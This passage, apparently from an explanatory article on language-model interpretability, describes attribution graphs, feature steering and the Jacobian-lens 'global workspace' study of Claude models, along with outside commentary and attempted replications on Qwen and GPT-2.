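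People also decide which features to merge, and another researcher might group them differently. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces this manual work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to models that process images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

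Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight from graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas example shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can combine two facts internally, but not how often it does so.

### Downstream connections and steering

Two features that look alike can affect the output differently because they feed into different later features. In its *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Anthropic describes two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green, and vocabulary projection gave green-related words for both. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

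The two features had different effects because they were connected to different later features. The researchers ranked these connections by their weights, adjusted for how the features are active together in real text. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

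To test whether this generalises, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would give 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
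| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and vocabulary projection | 0.446 |
| Those texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than vocabulary projection, but the gain is modest. In a group of five, the drop from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right feature up by about 0.4 places. With only ten groups, a few unusual features could account for much of the difference, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary. The researchers deliberately made the groups hard, though, by choosing features that were difficult to tell apart using the usual descriptions.

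### Representations a model can put into words

In a larger study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for concepts that many different computations can use. They reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small set of representations that it can report, control and reason with. They compare this set to the "global workspace" in neuroscience, from the theory that information becomes conscious when many brain processes gain access to it.

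They identified the set with the Jacobian lens, which averages the effect of a small change at layer l on the final vectors:

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average covers positions t, positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to produce a word from the word's use in one particular context. At layer l, the lens vector for token y is its unembedding row u(y) multiplied by J(l). Ordinary vocabulary projection is the special case in which J(l) is the identity matrix.

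Only about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the activations that a small number of lens vectors can form with positive weights. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

If the first layer is 0 and the last is 100, the J-space behaves like a workspace from about layer 38 to layer 92. Lens readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mainly predict the next token. Because the lens might fail in early layers, the researchers also looked for a change at layer 38 without using the lens. They mixed the input embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched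 abruptly to the other, much like the jumps between stable regions in other models.

### Replacing concepts in the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts by measuring an activation's coordinates along the two lens vectors and swapping them, leaving everything else unchanged. If the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (3, 0, 5) would become (0, 3, 5). When they made this swap on a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Neither animal's name appears in the prompt. Across 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

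Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which supports a separate intermediate step. If the lens vector for "spider" worked only because it already contained something about the number 8, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether the part of a concept inside the J-space matters more than the rest of it. They built concept vectors from average activations, split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

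| What they swapped | Reporting a chosen item: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part contained only 6–7% of the variance of the vectors in the reporting test and about 10–15% in the reasoning test. When the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the J-space indirectly, the remainder's success rate on two-step questions fell from 28% to 6%. The reporting result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. The reasoning result is more surprising, because the swapped concept never appeared in the answer.

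Claude can also control the contents of the J-space to some extent. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" was the top lens token in several layers. A concept appeared in the lens less often when Claude was told to ignore it than when told to concentrate on it, but more often than when the prompt gave no such instruction.

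One vector can serve several computations, though not reliably. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. In 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, similar swaps produced the intended answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best when the original concept was strongly present in the lens.

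### Groups of related words in the workspace

The J-space also represents whole categories. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which words were among the top 25 lens tokens in at least one workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were present at any time. When they came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including animals the model hadn't read yet. After the list switched to another category, the words from the first category disappeared within a few items.

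Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category using the lens vectors of its members, much as the centroid of the film-genre region in Llama-3.1-8B promoted the names of particular genres. But if animal words have similar lens vectors, any activation that scores high for some of them will score high for many others. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model also has a separate parent concept for "animal".

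### Active concepts that don't affect the output

Some features raise a word's score by default but serve another purpose in context. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", its features for "4 + 5" raise the score of "9". Other features indicate that the expression has another step, and later features use 9 as an intermediate result, so the model answers 27.

A concept can also affect one task and not another on the same text. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When the model was asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, so its presence doesn't show that the model is using it. The model must also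 represent the language in some other form, which is enough to continue the text.

Sometimes the relevant concept isn't in the J-space. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when it was asked how many characters a line had, and it answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks.

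The researchers then removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for likely next tokens. With the strongest version of this ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed, so simple tasks can bypass the J-space.

In the workspace layers, feed-forward layers amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, which may explain why concepts in the J-space can influence so many computations. The same layers amplify single neurons' output directions no more than random ones. This weight-based measurement feeds each direction into a layer by itself, so the effect in a real context could differ. Still, together with the two "green" features, it suggests that a concept's influence depends more on how many later components respond to it, and on what those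 components do, than on how much of the activation it occupies.

### Replies and replications

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models store intermediate results in a shared "cognitive space" but considers the lens only an approximate way to read it. Many concepts have no single token, and averaging over prompts adds noise.

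Nanda and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual results replicated, and instructions to think about a concept had a moderate effect. The workspace layers were less clearly defined, and the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental errors or a less capable model. For two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. In Qwen, the vectors for "France" and "Paris" may overlap, so the swap is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning than it is in Claude.

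Small models may also differ. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner found that ordinary vocabulary projection predicted the next token better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Ordinary projection also predicted later tokens better. But it works unusually well in GPT-2, and these tests measured prediction rather than reasoning, so they are weak evidence about whether a workspace exists.

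The comparison with the brain is more contested. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, see many close parallels, but they point out that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent activity, which a transformer largely lacks within a single pass. Patrick Butlin and colleagues add that the study doesn't identify separate specialised modules for a workspace to connect. They also note that even if the model has access to information, this might not be enough for subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.
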